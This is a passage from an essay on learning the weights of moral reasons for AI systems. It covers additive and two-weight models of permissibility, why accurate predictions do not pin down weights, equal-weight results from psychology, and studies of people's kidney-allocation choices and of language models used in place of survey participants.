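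A designer with a finite list can avoid this problem by giving a prohibition a large enough weight. If 50 other entries weigh at most 5 each and none is an amplifier, they add up to at most 250, so a prohibition with a weight of 251 always prevails. The guarantee ends when somebody adds more entries or lets a reason's weight grow with the number of people it concerns. In the second case, no finite weight can make the prohibition hold regardless of how many people are concerned.

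In *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019) accept that an absolute principle might need an infinite weight if it must be expressed as a weight at all. But killing one person and killing five would then both come out at minus infinity, so the system could not rank one as the lesser evil. A one in a billion chance of an infinitely bad act would also be infinitely bad, which would rule out driving to work. Baum and colleagues mention that a tiny chance might suffice to make a principle binding, and that infinite weights could produce dilemmas in which no option is permissible.

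The alternative is a separate rule that removes forbidden options before any weights are added. Baum and colleagues illustrate it with a hospital robot that looks after up to three patients. One patient needs resuscitation now, but afterwards the robot would not have enough power to reach its charging station. If it expects further emergencies, abandoning the patient and going to recharge may have the highest expected benefit. Baum and colleagues want a robot that would never do this, partly because nobody who saw it happen would trust the robot again. Their rule therefore removes recharging as an option whenever the current request has high priority. The robot then chooses the most useful remaining option, picking at random if several are equally good.

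The filter works only if the robot has the relevant facts. In an example from Baum and colleagues, the robot finds out what a patient wants only when it reaches them, because patients who could state their own priority might always claim an emergency. For such uncertain cases, Baum and colleagues return to weighing, combining each principle's importance with the probability that it applies. This brings back the question of how large a weight must be, so the firm guarantee covers only cases where the facts are clear.

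Undercutters, which cancel other reasons, cannot replace a filter that rules out forbidden acts. A designer could let a prohibition cancel every reason in favour of the forbidden act, but the act would still have a total, say −5. If the only alternative has a total of −8, the system still chooses the forbidden act.

### Permitted but not required

The highest-total rule also has trouble with a much more common verdict, that either of two options is permissible. Tucker gives the example of spending money on a dinner out when the same money would do more good at an effective charity. Most people think either is fine. Under the highest-total rule, both can be fine only if their totals are exactly equal. But then eating out would be wrong if the charity could do slightly more with the money, and few people believe that.

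Tucker's explanation gives each reason the two weights mentioned earlier: justifying weight, which pushes an act towards being permissible, and requiring weight, which pushes the alternatives towards being impermissible. We can measure both weights for your enjoyment of eating out by asking how many hungry children the money could feed instead with eating out still permissible, and how many with it still required. Tucker supposes that eating out is permissible even if the money would feed five children, but not required even if it would feed only one. Your enjoyment then has at least five times as much justifying weight as requiring weight.

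An act is permissible against an alternative if its justifying weight is at least as great as the alternative's requiring weight. With more than two options, an act must pass this test against each of the others to be permissible.

The Café or Kid case, which Tucker takes from the philosopher Frances Kamm, shows how much this changes. A child is trapped in a burning building. You can save the child and suffer severe burns, keep your promise to meet a friend at a café, or stand by and watch. Yu and colleagues set out Tucker's numbers for each pair of options:

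| Pair | Justifying weight | Requiring weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café or standing by | café 25, standing by 0 | café 25, standing by 0 | you must go to the café |
| Café or saving | café 525, saving 100 | café 25, saving 100 | either is permissible |
| Saving or standing by | saving 100, standing by 500 | saving 100, standing by 0 | either is permissible |

The promise has a justifying weight of 25 and a requiring weight of 25, and the child's life has 100 of each. Avoiding the burns has a justifying weight of 500 but no requiring weight, so you may decline to attempt the rescue, but you are not required to stay out of the fire. If all three options are open, you may go to the café or save the child, but you may not stand and watch.

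No set of single totals, one for each option, can produce all of these verdicts. Café and saving are both permissible, so their totals must be equal. Saving and standing by are also both permissible, so their totals must be equal too. Café and standing by would then have equal totals, but the verdict is that you must not stand by if you could go to the café.

Giving each option a single total would work if all three were always available together, since going to the café and saving someone could tie above standing by. But under those totals, you would also have to walk into the fire when you had made no promise and your only alternative was to stand by. A learned system applies the same weights to every case, so it cannot avoid this conflict.

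An option's pair of weights must also be able to change with the alternative. If standing by always had a justifying weight of 500, it would be permissible even when the alternative was the café, whose requiring weight is only 25. But avoiding burns supports standing by only when the alternative involves burns. Yu and colleagues therefore attach each reason to a pair of options, and study separately what follows if reasons and their weights stay the same from one comparison to the next. A program that learned such a model would have to learn two numbers for each reason and which comparisons the reason applies to. The ordinary sum is the special case in which every reason justifies exactly as much as it requires and counts the same in every comparison.

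### Ties that learned weights break

A program that learns decimal weights will rarely produce an exact tie, even where a tie would be the right answer. The cake example had such a tie when your niece regretted the theft but the promise still stood. If the program learns a weight of 2.03 for the promise instead of 2, you are required to eat the cake, and if it learns 1.97, you are required to give the cake away.

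In the experiments by Alcaraz and colleagues, the original weights had one decimal place, so some of the computer-generated verdicts could contain ties. The search drew its replacement weights from a continuous range, where different sets of weights almost never have the same sum. Options can still tie if they have no reasons for or against them, since they all score 0, or if their scores depend only on weights that the search has never changed, since those weights are all still equal. Otherwise, the system will nearly always output that one option is required, however small the difference in scores.

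One remedy is to treat totals as tied if they differ by less than some tolerance. This handles the cake case and can even handle Café or Kid. With totals of 2 for the café, 1 for saving and 0 for standing by, a tolerance of 1.5 gives all three pairwise verdicts.

This approach fails on a slightly larger example. Suppose you could save one, two or three children from the fire, with the same burns each time. By Tucker's numbers, at 100 for each child, all three rescues remain optional compared with standing by. But if you do go in, you must save three rather than two, and two rather than one, because leaving a child behind wouldn't reduce your burns. For all the rescues to be optional, each total must lie within the tolerance of the total for standing by, so the totals for saving one and saving three can differ by at most twice the tolerance. No totals can meet this condition, because three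 must beat two, and two must beat one, by more than the tolerance each time, which puts three ahead of one by more than twice the tolerance.

### Reasons without exact weights

Perhaps reasons should not be given exact numbers. Keeling quotes the philosopher John Broome, who accepts that reasons can be weighed but thinks it often inappropriate to attach anything as precise as a number to them. One way to model this is to give each reason a range. If a promise has a weight between 2 and 4, and somebody's need has a weight between 3 and 5, neither is heavier for every choice of weights within those ranges. This remains true if the need becomes slightly greater, say 3.1 to 5.1, so the verdict "either is fine" no longer depends on an exact tie.

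Replacing exact weights with ranges does not remove Keeling's dilemma. If two factors each have a weight between 0.5 and 1, absent factors again score −1, and only one factor obtains, the total lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Either factor is then enough if we ought to act whenever at least one choice of weights within the ranges favours acting, but both are needed if every choice must favour it. Neither rule covers both patterns, and Keeling proves that other ranges fail as well. Keeling argues that exact weights contain too little information to separate the patterns, and that ranges contain even less. The objection to scoring absent factors as −1 applies here too.

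Tucker discusses a more radical proposal by the philosopher Ruth Chang, that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equal. A career in music and a career in law might be an example, if a small rise in the lawyer's salary would not make law the better choice. Totals cannot represent parity, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Tucker thinks that giving each reason two weights explains everything parity explains about which options are permissible, and more, so ethics does not need parity.

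Knoks and Slavkovik raise a similar difficulty with a more everyday example. Smoking a cigarette is pleasant but unhealthy, while going for a run is healthy but uncomfortable. If each activity gets a single reward number, it can be good or bad in only one respect. People may well choose between the two without having any rate for converting pleasure into health. A system that learns from their choices will still estimate such a rate and apply it to the next case.

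### What can be said for adding

Adding the weights of reasons is simple and workable, and it fits the experience of considerations pulling us in different directions. It also makes sense of a common method in ethics, in which we change one fact, hold the others fixed and see whether the verdict changes. If reasons did not make separate contributions, we could learn little about other cases from such comparisons.

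Tucker argues that many counterexamples misunderstand what adding weights involves. Suppose you like red things. An item's being red is a reason to buy it, and so is its being bright red, but together they don't give you twice as much reason. The philosophers John Hawthorne and Ofra Magidor take this to count against addition. Tucker replies that physical weights behave in the same way. You can't find a phone's weight by adding the weight of its processor to the weight of the whole phone, because this counts the processor twice. If we count each thing only once, the example no longer counts against addition. Tucker claims to have an answer to every alleged counterexample so far, but would not be surprised if a new one succeeded.

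This defence makes the list of reasons hard to write, because a learning program cannot tell that "red" and "bright red" overlap. It will assign each a weight that suits the training cases, and may then count the same thing twice when the two occur in a new combination. Similarly, the reply that only basic reasons add up helps a designer only if there is an agreed list of them, and Keeling points out that there is none.

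Alcaraz and colleagues also cite the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood, who defends sums with what he calls a reasons aggregation theorem. Tucker is less committed to sums and has a fallback version of the two-weight model that drops addition, because the model depends on how justifying weight compares with requiring weight, however each total is reached. Alcaraz and colleagues say that other rules could, in principle, replace the sum in normative graphs too.

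## Why accurate predictions do not show that the weights are right

A program may predict people's verdicts well with the wrong weights, even where a sum of weights can produce every verdict they give. Very different weights often lead to the same verdicts, so counting correct predictions cannot show which weights are right.

### Two judged cases and three reasons

Suppose people have judged two cases involving three reasons, a, b and c. In one case a outweighs b, and in the other b and c together outweigh a. Weights of 3, 2 and 2 fit both judgements, because 3 is more than 2 and 2 + 2 is more than 3. Weights of 3, 2 and 100 fit them too. In a new case with a and b on one side and c on the other, a and b win by 5 to 2 under the first set of weights but lose by 100 to 5 under the second.

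Less extreme weights, such as 1, 0.5 and 5, also fit both cases and favour c in the new one. These are within the range from 0 to 5 that Alcaraz and colleagues search. If we draw three weights at random from this range and keep only the sets that fit both cases, a quarter of those sets favour c and three-quarters favour a and b. Adding a thousand more cases of the same two kinds would not change these shares.

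Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every weight in a plain sum changes no verdict, so a weight of 4 is meaningful only relative to the other weights. Other ambiguity can matter when the cases change. If your niece is hungry and would also enjoy the cake in every training case about it, those cases constrain only the sum of the two weights. Weights of 3 for hunger and 2 for enjoyment then fit as well as 5 and 0, or 0 and 5. But these weights can give different verdicts in a new case where your niece has just had lunch and would still enjoy some cake.

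Statisticians meet the same problem when two variables nearly always move together. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) describes a pool of nearly equally good models of an artificial data set with 1,000 variables. Variable 599 appeared in place of variable 600 with a similar importance score, so the data gave little reason to prefer either.

### The wrong formula, random verdicts and equal weights

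Alcaraz and colleagues generated their artificial cases from weights they knew, so they could have compared the learned weights with the true ones. They reported only how many verdicts the program got right. Three experiments they ran after the main one suggest that the number of correct verdicts is a poor guide to whether the learned weights are accurate. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on new cases for each of the four formulas for final weights.

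| Formula used for learning | Cases from the same formula | Cases from the other formulas | 40% chance of a random training verdict | Every weight set to 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 (additive) | 90.3 | 94.5 to 95.4 | 90.6 | 62.0 |
| f2 (multiplicative) | 92.1 | 93.3 to 95.7 | 92.6 | 69.1 |
| f3 (mixed) | 94.7 | 92.7 to 95.2 | 94.7 | 72.6 |
| f4 (mixed) | 94.6 | 93.0 to 95.2 | 94.2 | 72.5 |

In one experiment, the program used one formula to learn from cases that another formula had generated. Accuracy stayed between 92.7% and 95.7%. The two mixed formulas were, on average, about half a point less accurate on other formulas' cases than on their own, but this compares results on different data sets. On each data set, the formula that had generated the verdicts was the least accurate of the four. It trailed the others by 2 to 3 points on the additive and multiplicative data. On the rest,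 it trailed by about a point or less, a gap that could easily be due to chance over 20 runs.

Alcaraz and colleagues welcome this because a designer who picks the wrong formula loses little. But it is a problem for anyone who wants to use the weights to learn how much each reason matters. Suppose your niece's regret ought to reduce the weight of her theft from 3 to 2. Under the additive formula, the regret needs a weight of 1, and under the other three it needs a weight of 0.5. If programs using either kind of formula get about 95% of verdicts right, we can't use their accuracy to decide how much regret matters.

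In another experiment, Alcaraz and colleagues gave each training case a 10% to 40% chance of having its verdict replaced by a random set of options. They expected accuracy to fall rapidly as this chance rose, but it stayed between 90.4% and 95.3%. Even at 40%, every formula was within half a percentage point of its accuracy on clean cases. They conclude that the method is fit for real-world data.

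That conclusion goes too far, because the experiment did not test mistakes that most human judges share or false verdicts planted deliberately. Random verdicts seldom match any candidate weighting, so they lower every candidate's score by about the same amount, and the best candidate still scores highest. A shared mistake would shift all the weights in one direction, and planted verdicts might do the same.

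### How much the hand-drawn graph contributes

Because the accuracy was so steady, Alcaraz and colleagues suspected that much of it came from the graph itself. They skipped the learning, gave every entry a weight of 2.5, and still got 62% to 73% of the verdicts right, averaged over 1,000 runs. Each case had five options, so picking one at random would have been right at most a fifth of the time. The genetic algorithm starts from these weights, so this is roughly its accuracy before any learning.

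Setting every weight in the cake graph to 2.5 makes a child's hunger count no more than her enjoyment of cake, but the additive formula still gives mostly correct verdicts. The five original reasons give eating 5 and giving 2.5, so you must eat the cake, as before. Adding the regret and the release gives eating 2.5 and giving 5, so you must give it away, also as before. The equal weights also reproduce the tie when the regret holds but the release does not, and they give the right verdict when the niece never stole anything. Of the five variants described earlier, they fail only on the one where the niece is a thief but not hungry, for which they produce a tie.

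Alcaraz and colleagues conclude that good weights account for only around 30 to 40 percentage points of accuracy, but the gain in their results is smaller. Learned weights are more accurate than equal weights by 28 points for the additive formula, 23 for the multiplicative one and 22 for each of the mixed ones. Their estimate is closer to the gap between equal weights and a perfect score, which is 27 to 38 points. The comparison is approximate because they do not state how large the graphs in the equal-weight test were.

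A gain of 22 to 28 points is still large. Learning removes between three-quarters and four-fifths of the errors that equal weights make, so the weights do matter. But most of the correct verdicts come from the graph, which people have to supply. In these tests the graph was also perfect, because the program was given the same graph that had generated the verdicts. People drawing a graph of a real moral problem can't count on getting it exactly right. Alcaraz acknowledges in the later thesis that finding the exceptions to a norm, and the exceptions to those exceptions, may be even harder than writing down the norms themselves.

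### Equal weights in psychology

Psychologists had found decades earlier that equal weights can predict surprisingly well. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared several ways of using a weighted sum to predict an outcome, such as a graduate student's grades from test scores and ratings. Regression chooses the weights that best fit known outcomes. A simpler method is to put all the variables on a common scale, decide whether each one should raise or lower the prediction, and weight them equally. The table shows the correlation between the predictions and three outcomes, where 1 would be perfect.

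| Outcome | Fitted weights on new data | Equal weights | Random weights with the right signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Students' first-year grades, Illinois | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Later faculty ratings, Oregon | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.39 |

Equal weights beat fitted ones in two of the three. Even random weights predicted fairly well on average, across 10,000 sets for each outcome. Dawes explains this by a "flat maximum", meaning that near the best weights, large changes in the weights make little difference to the predictions. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at 0.80, although they give more weight to different variables.

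These models also depend on people to choose the variables and their direction. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, retells Dawes's example of a model that subtracts how often a couple argue from how often they have sex, so the weights are 1 and −1. Of 30 happy couples, 28 had sex more often than they argued, and Dawes reports that all 12 unhappy couples in the same study argued more often.

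Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) state in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* that equal weights can outperform fitted weights when data are scarce and the errors in estimating the weights are larger than the true differences between them. Dawes said fitted weights need 15 or 20 observations per variable. Alcaraz and colleagues had 200 cases for 50 entries, or four each, and their learned weights still easily outperformed equal weights. However, their cases were generated from exact weights, whereas the grades and diagnoses that Dawes studied depended on much that the variables did not record. Human moral judgements may well be closer to Dawes's data, so anyone who learns weights from them should report what equal weights would have scored.

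Dawes's result seems to hold only as long as the variables are not negatively correlated. If X and Y have a correlation of −0.8, X + 2Y and 2X + Y no longer correlate at all. Moral dilemmas tend to involve such negative correlations. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, note that choosing between two kidney patients can pose a dilemma when different features favour different patients. The weights therefore matter most in hard cases, and a test made up mainly of easy cases will miss most of the errors that wrong weights cause.

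Some people may actually use equal weights. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) describes participants in kidney-allocation research who just counted the features in each patient's favour. Others cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Suppose the training cases include only patients with no dependents or two. A linear model that gives each dependent a weight of 1 can perfectly fit a person who cares only whether there are any. But it will favour a patient with three dependents over a patient with one, though this person sees no difference. Cousins and colleagues built models that first transform each feature, for instance by applying a threshold, and then combine the results. These models matched or exceeded the accuracy of earlier ones, so the earlier models' accuracy had not shown that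 people decide by adding up weighted features.

### The same problem with rewards and arguments

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward an agent is pursuing from its behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that giving every action the same reward makes all behaviour optimal, so that reward fits whatever the agent does. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that several rewards can fit equally well even with infinite data. *Learning from Failures* (2025) still calls this a fundamental obstacle for modern methods.

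Moral verdicts are more informative in one respect. A single verdict that one option is required shows that the weights are not all zero, because if they were, every option would tie. Different sets of weights can still fit the same verdicts, but this does not always matter. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that we often need not find the one true reward, because all the plausible ones may lead to the same outcome in a given application. Likewise, a hospital can use any of the fitting weights if they all agree on every case it faces. But it has to know that they agree, and it cannot learn this from a single set of weights.

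Research on weighted argumentation shows what kind of data would settle the weights. There, each argument has an initial weight, which the arguments attacking it reduce to a final strength. Oren, Yun and colleagues (2022), in *The Inverse Problem for Argumentation Gradual Semantics*, asked whether one can work backwards from a desired ranking of the arguments to initial weights that produce it. In *Analytical Solutions for the Inverse Problem within Gradual Semantics* (2022), they and a further co-author proved that for a broad class of formulas, the exact final strengths of all the arguments determine the initial weights uniquely. One of these formulas is

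final strength = initial weight ÷ (1 + sum of the attackers' final strengths)

If an argument's final strength is 0.4 and its only attacker's is 0.5, its initial weight must be 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6. If only a ranking is given, the method must first choose target strengths that match the ranking, and different targets give different weights.

*Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (Kampik, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies how to reverse a decision, such as the rejection of a credit application, by changing initial weights. In the paper's example, it is enough to raise one argument's weight by slightly more than 1, to raise it by 2, or to change two arguments' weights by 2 in total. A verdict in a normative graph is also only a ranking of totals, so different sets of weights can produce the same verdict.

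Asking judges for numbers instead of verdicts may not reveal the right weights either. Oren and Yun (2025), in *Eliciting Rational Initial Weights in Gradual Argumentation*, argue that people struggle to name an exact value and confuse an argument's initial weight with its strength after the other arguments have had their effect. They propose asking for a range for each argument, removing the values that no initial weights could produce, and then sampling possible weights. *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (2026) asks only for a preference ordering and uses a formula to turn it into scores between 0 and 1. This is easier for people, but the exact scores depend partly on the formula.

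### What a percentage of correct verdicts hides

Suppose two programs each judge 300 cases. The first makes 30 mistakes, all in cases where two options are equally good and it picks one instead of calling a tie. The second makes 10 mistakes, each time picking an option whose true total is 10 below the best. The second program is more accurate, at 97% against 90%, but the first never picks an option when a better one is available.

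A better measure would add up how far each chosen option falls short of the best one. For artificial cases, where the true weights are known, this takes one more line of code. For real cases, someone has to judge how serious each mistake would be.

Critics similarly objected to Dawes that correlations ignore how much harm different errors do, such as turning away a qualified student or admitting a marginal one. Dawes replied that most social choices involve picking the best from a set, which requires a good ranking, and that the critics had not specified how harmful each error was. The reply is partly convincing for correlations, because large errors lower a correlation more than small ones do. It does not justify relying on a plain count of correct verdicts, which treats large and small errors alike.

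Accuracy also depends on how often each kind of case comes up. If a and b oppose c in only one case in a hundred, a program with the wrong weight for c gets every such case wrong but loses only one percentage point of accuracy. If c is a feature of certain patients, the errors all affect those patients.

The weights also matter to anyone who relies on them for an explanation. A hospital might tell a patient that the decision went against them because the system gives c a weight of 100, when a weight of 2 fits the training cases equally well. Medical statistics has the same problem. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) takes it as established that equally accurate models differ on which genes matter, and examines how researchers' choice of settings determines which genes they report. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) points out that the parameters of a linear model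 show how important a variable is only in that model. The main attraction of these systems is that people can inspect the weights, but this is of limited use if the next run of the program could have produced different ones.

### Tests that would narrow the weights down

The simplest remedy is to report every weight as a range. Statisticians call the models that fit nearly as well as the best one a Rashomon set, and they can show how much a variable's importance varies across it. When reasons have no modifiers, each verdict is an inequality between sums, so standard optimisation software can find the smallest and largest value of each weight consistent with all the verdicts. In the example with a, b and c, fixing a at 3 sets the scale. Then b can be anything below 3, and c can be anything above 3 − b, with no upper limit. If the verdicts contradict one another, the ranges can cover all the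 weightings that reproduce nearly as many verdicts as the best one.

Modifiers make the range of fitting weights harder to calculate, but a designer can run the genetic algorithm many times from different random starts and compare the results. The range is at least as wide as the spread among the runs, and may be wider because the search may miss other weights that fit. The designer can also use these runs to check a new case. If sets of weights that fit the training cases give different answers to the new one, the training cases have not settled it, and the program should not present its answer as if they had.

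*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh et al., 2026) takes this approach to rewards. It describes the whole set of rewards that fit the behaviour of several imperfect demonstrators, and proves that adding data never enlarges the set. The set is guaranteed to shrink if a new demonstrator does something the earlier ones did not, and does it well enough. For moral weights, too, the useful new cases are those on which the remaining candidates disagree.

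Choosing such cases can let us ask far fewer questions. In the example, we could ask whether c outweighs a. It does in half of the randomly drawn weightings that fit the first two cases, so either answer eliminates half of them. If a outweighs c, then a and b together must also outweigh c, which settles the disputed case. If c outweighs a, the remaining weightings are evenly split on the disputed case, so we should ask about that next.

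Keswani and colleagues tested this strategy, called active learning, on simulated people who chose between pairs of patients. They measured how often the learned model agreed with the person on 1,000 new comparisons, and how far the learned weights were from the person's true ones. The two measures followed similar patterns, so better predictions can accompany more accurate weights when the cases are varied and the person really adds up weights. Alcaraz and colleagues could add the second measurement to their experiments.

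Active learning did not always help. With five features, one version usually recovered within about 20 comparisons after a simulated person's preferences changed. With ten features, it often did no better than asking about random pairs, and sometimes did worse. Active learning also lost most of its advantage when the simulated person followed a very different kind of rule from the one the program was fitting, such as thresholds instead of a weighted sum. Such a person has no true weights to find, so more questions only bring the program closer to the best weighted-sum approximation of the person's rule.

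## Human judgements as training data

Real people may not assign weights to reasons at all, unlike simulated people, whose weights are set by a researcher. Much of the evidence on this comes from asking people to choose between hypothetical kidney patients.

### From choices to weights

To learn weights from such choices, a program usually fits a Bradley-Terry model, which gives every patient a score and assumes that people choose the higher-scoring patient more often:

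ln(probability of choosing A ÷ probability of choosing B) = score of A − score of B

The score is again a weighted sum. Suppose the only two features are the number of dependents and the years of life a transplant would add, and a person's weights are 0.8 per dependent and 0.1 per year. Patient A has two dependents and would gain 5 years, for a score of 2.1. Patient B has no dependents and would gain 15 years, for a score of 1.5. The difference is 0.6, so the model predicts that this person chooses A about 65% of the time. The prediction would be 50% for a difference of 0 and 95% for a difference of 3.

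Fitting the model means running this calculation backwards, from choices to weights. If the person chose A 65 times out of 100, A's score must exceed B's by about ln(65/35), or 0.62. Suppose two other patients differ only in that one has a dependent, and the person chooses that patient 69 times out of 100. The weight of a dependent is then ln(69/31), or 0.80. Two dependents add 1.6 to A's score, so B's ten extra years must be worth about 0.98, or roughly 0.1 per year. In practice nobody answers the same question 100 times, so the program uses many different pairs and looks for the weights that make all the recorded choices most probable.

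The ratio of the weights shows how the person trades one feature against another, here eight years of life for one dependent. The overall size of the weights shows how predictable the person is. Doubling both weights, for example, raises the 65% to 77%. Someone who answers erratically therefore gets small weights for everything, even if they care deeply about the features.

### How often people change their answers

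Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested whether people give the same answer when they face the same moral choice again. They recruited 30 people online for one study and 82 for another, and showed them 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled to make the pairs harder to recognise. Many people dropped out, so the results cover only those who answered at least half of the questions, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

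On the easy pairs, where almost everyone agreed, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the controversial pairs, Boerstler and colleagues report that people departed from their usual answer around 10% to 18% of the time, although their figures for the four individual pairs range only from 10% to 14%. Someone who tossed a coin for every answer would do so about 41% of the time over 20 repeats, so people were much more consistent than chance. Still, 47 of the 52 participants in the second study changed their answer to a repeated pair at least once.

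Haste does not seem to explain the changes. In one controversial pair, the first patient would gain 10 years, had an elderly dependent and had waited longer, while the second would gain 20 years but was obese and had no dependents. People took 13.7 seconds on average when they changed from their usual answer to this pair, and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. Changes were also more common when a person's fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. A Bradley-Terry model predicts this because it treats such close calls as nearly random, so changed answers do not by themselves refute the method. But answers to close calls, though the least reliable, also reveal the most about the point at which a person's preference switches from one patient to the other.

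Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. As a control, they did the same with artificial answers generated by a fixed rule. The table shows the percentage of predictions on which two models agreed, for models that combine many decision trees.

| Models compared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
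| Fixed artificial rule, different sessions | 88.3 | 88.6 |
| Same person, different sessions | 80.9 | 79.6 |
| Different people, all sessions together | 75.2 | 73.4 |

Even the artificial fixed rule scored below 100%, because 60 answers are too few to determine a model precisely. Real people scored another 7 to 9 points lower, which Boerstler and colleagues take as evidence that people change how they decide. This evidence is weak, since someone whose weights never changed but who wavered on close calls would also score below the fixed rule. People's answers matched their own earlier models only about 6 points more often than they matched other people's models, but this comparison is uneven because the other people's models had up to ten times as many answers to learn from.

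A larger follow-up gives better evidence that the changes matter for prediction. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions comparing patients described by eight features each. On average, people changed their answers to repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Models trained separately for each person had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least steady people than for the 147 steadiest. In three of four tests, the models for the least steady group also became less accurate as the number of questions since training increased.

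Even the steadiest group came to rely more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. They may have become tired and taken a short cut, in which case a designer should trust their early answers, or they may have worked out what they really thought, in which case the later answers are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that records of choices cannot show which explanation is right for an individual, because they leave out why the person changed.

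Why people's answers change also affects whether it helps to choose each question based on their earlier answers. Keswani and colleagues simulated this approach with two kinds of noise. When the simulated people had fixed weights and erred only in comparing the final scores, the better of two adaptive methods beat random questions even with a lot of noise. When the weights themselves varied from one question to the next, this advantage disappeared at almost every noise level. The repeated-choice studies do not establish which kind of noise real people have.

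### How people explain their choices

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 20 members of the US public about who should get a kidney. Each person discussed which features matter, then chose between patients in three pairs. Two of the pairs came from the study by Boerstler and colleagues.

Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Some counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Another participant looked first at the years of life each patient would gain, and considered dependents only if those gains were close.

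That last rule sounds reasonable, but no scoring system can reproduce it. Suppose "close" means within five years, and consider three patients:

| Patient | Years gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 |
| Y | 14 | 1 |
| Z | 18 | 0 |

The rule favours X over Y and Y over Z because the years are close in both pairs, so it goes by dependents. But it favours Z over X because their years differ by eight, which is not close. No way of calculating scores can match all three choices, because X would have to score higher than Y, Y higher than Z, and Z higher than X.

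Four participants changed their minds during the interview. One had said that a patient's future working hours shouldn't matter, then found themselves using the hours as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgements, and some of them said more information about the patients might change their decisions.

People also valued the same feature for different reasons. Some took a long wait as a sign of urgent need, some as a measure of how much the patient had suffered, and others thought it fair to serve people in order. These normative reasons can support different decisions, as when a patient has waited for years but is in no immediate danger. A program that learns one weight for waiting time cannot distinguish between these reasons.

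The interviews also offer some support for weights. When the researchers described five ways of deciding, many participants said that giving each feature a priority and adding up the priorities came closest to what they did. But they could say which features mattered more, not give exact numbers. Thirteen of the 20 participants thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, and 17 wanted cautious use with substantial human oversight.

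Cousins and colleagues designed their models, which transform each feature before combining them, to capture rules like these. They tested the models on 15 and 40 participants from the two studies by Boerstler and colleagues, and predicted 90% of choices correctly in both. This was hardly better than an ordinary weighted sum, which got 90% and 89%, but the new models described how people decide in a different way. In the model fitted to one participant, years of life mattered only when a patient had no dependents. It predicted 78% of that participant's choices correctly, against 76% for the weighted sum, and this gap is too small to show which description is correct. Better evidence comes from simulated people whose rules the researchers had written. The model recovered details of those rules, such as a threshold of six years on the waiting list. However, the fitted models give each patient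 a score, so they could not reproduce the cycle between X, Y and Z.

### Language models in place of people

Some researchers use language models to simulate survey participants, which is cheaper than asking people. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) put questions from earlier kidney studies to nine language models released in 2024 and 2025 and compared the models' answers with people's.

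The models mostly agreed with the human majority when patients differed only in age or drinking, and when one patient was clearly the better candidate. They diverged from it when features conflicted. People generally put age before drinking habits, but might choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had a history of cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependents, the opposite of the human majority. Newer models may rank patients differently, but anyone who replaces survey participants with a model has to check that model's choices against people's.

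The models' answers also showed less disagreement than people's. Across 14 pairs, 17% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of each model's answers. When Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin, people chose it far more often than the models did. A designer who learned weights from the models' answers would see almost no disagreement on questions that divide people.

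Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new examples, brought models' answers closer to people's. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four smaller models on 30 choices from each of 132 people, then tested them on ten more choices per person. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 58% to 77% correct. A simple decision tree trained on the same choices reached 78%. Both figures may be close to the limit, because the fine-tuned model was given only the patients' descriptions, not who was choosing. If a quarter of people would pick the other patient, a model that gives everyone the same answer can be right at most three-quarters of the time.

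When the training data included coin flips by people who were undecided, the fine-tuned models learned to flip coins too, but mostly in the wrong cases. More than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

### From what people think to what is right

The problems so far have been about measurement. Even if a dataset recorded everyone's settled views without error, the weights learned from it would reflect what people think, and those views could still be wrong.

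Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, argue that programs which learn ethics from human behaviour or judgements risk the naturalistic fallacy, the attempt to derive an "ought" from an "is". Applied to kidneys, the faulty argument would be:

Most people would give the kidney to the lighter drinker.

Therefore, the hospital ought to give the kidney to the lighter drinker.

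The first sentence describes people and the second prescribes what a hospital should do, so the second doesn't follow from the first. It would follow if we added the premise that hospitals ought to do whatever most people would do. Kim and colleagues accept that such a premise can make the inference valid, but the premise itself must then be justified, and no survey of opinions can justify it.

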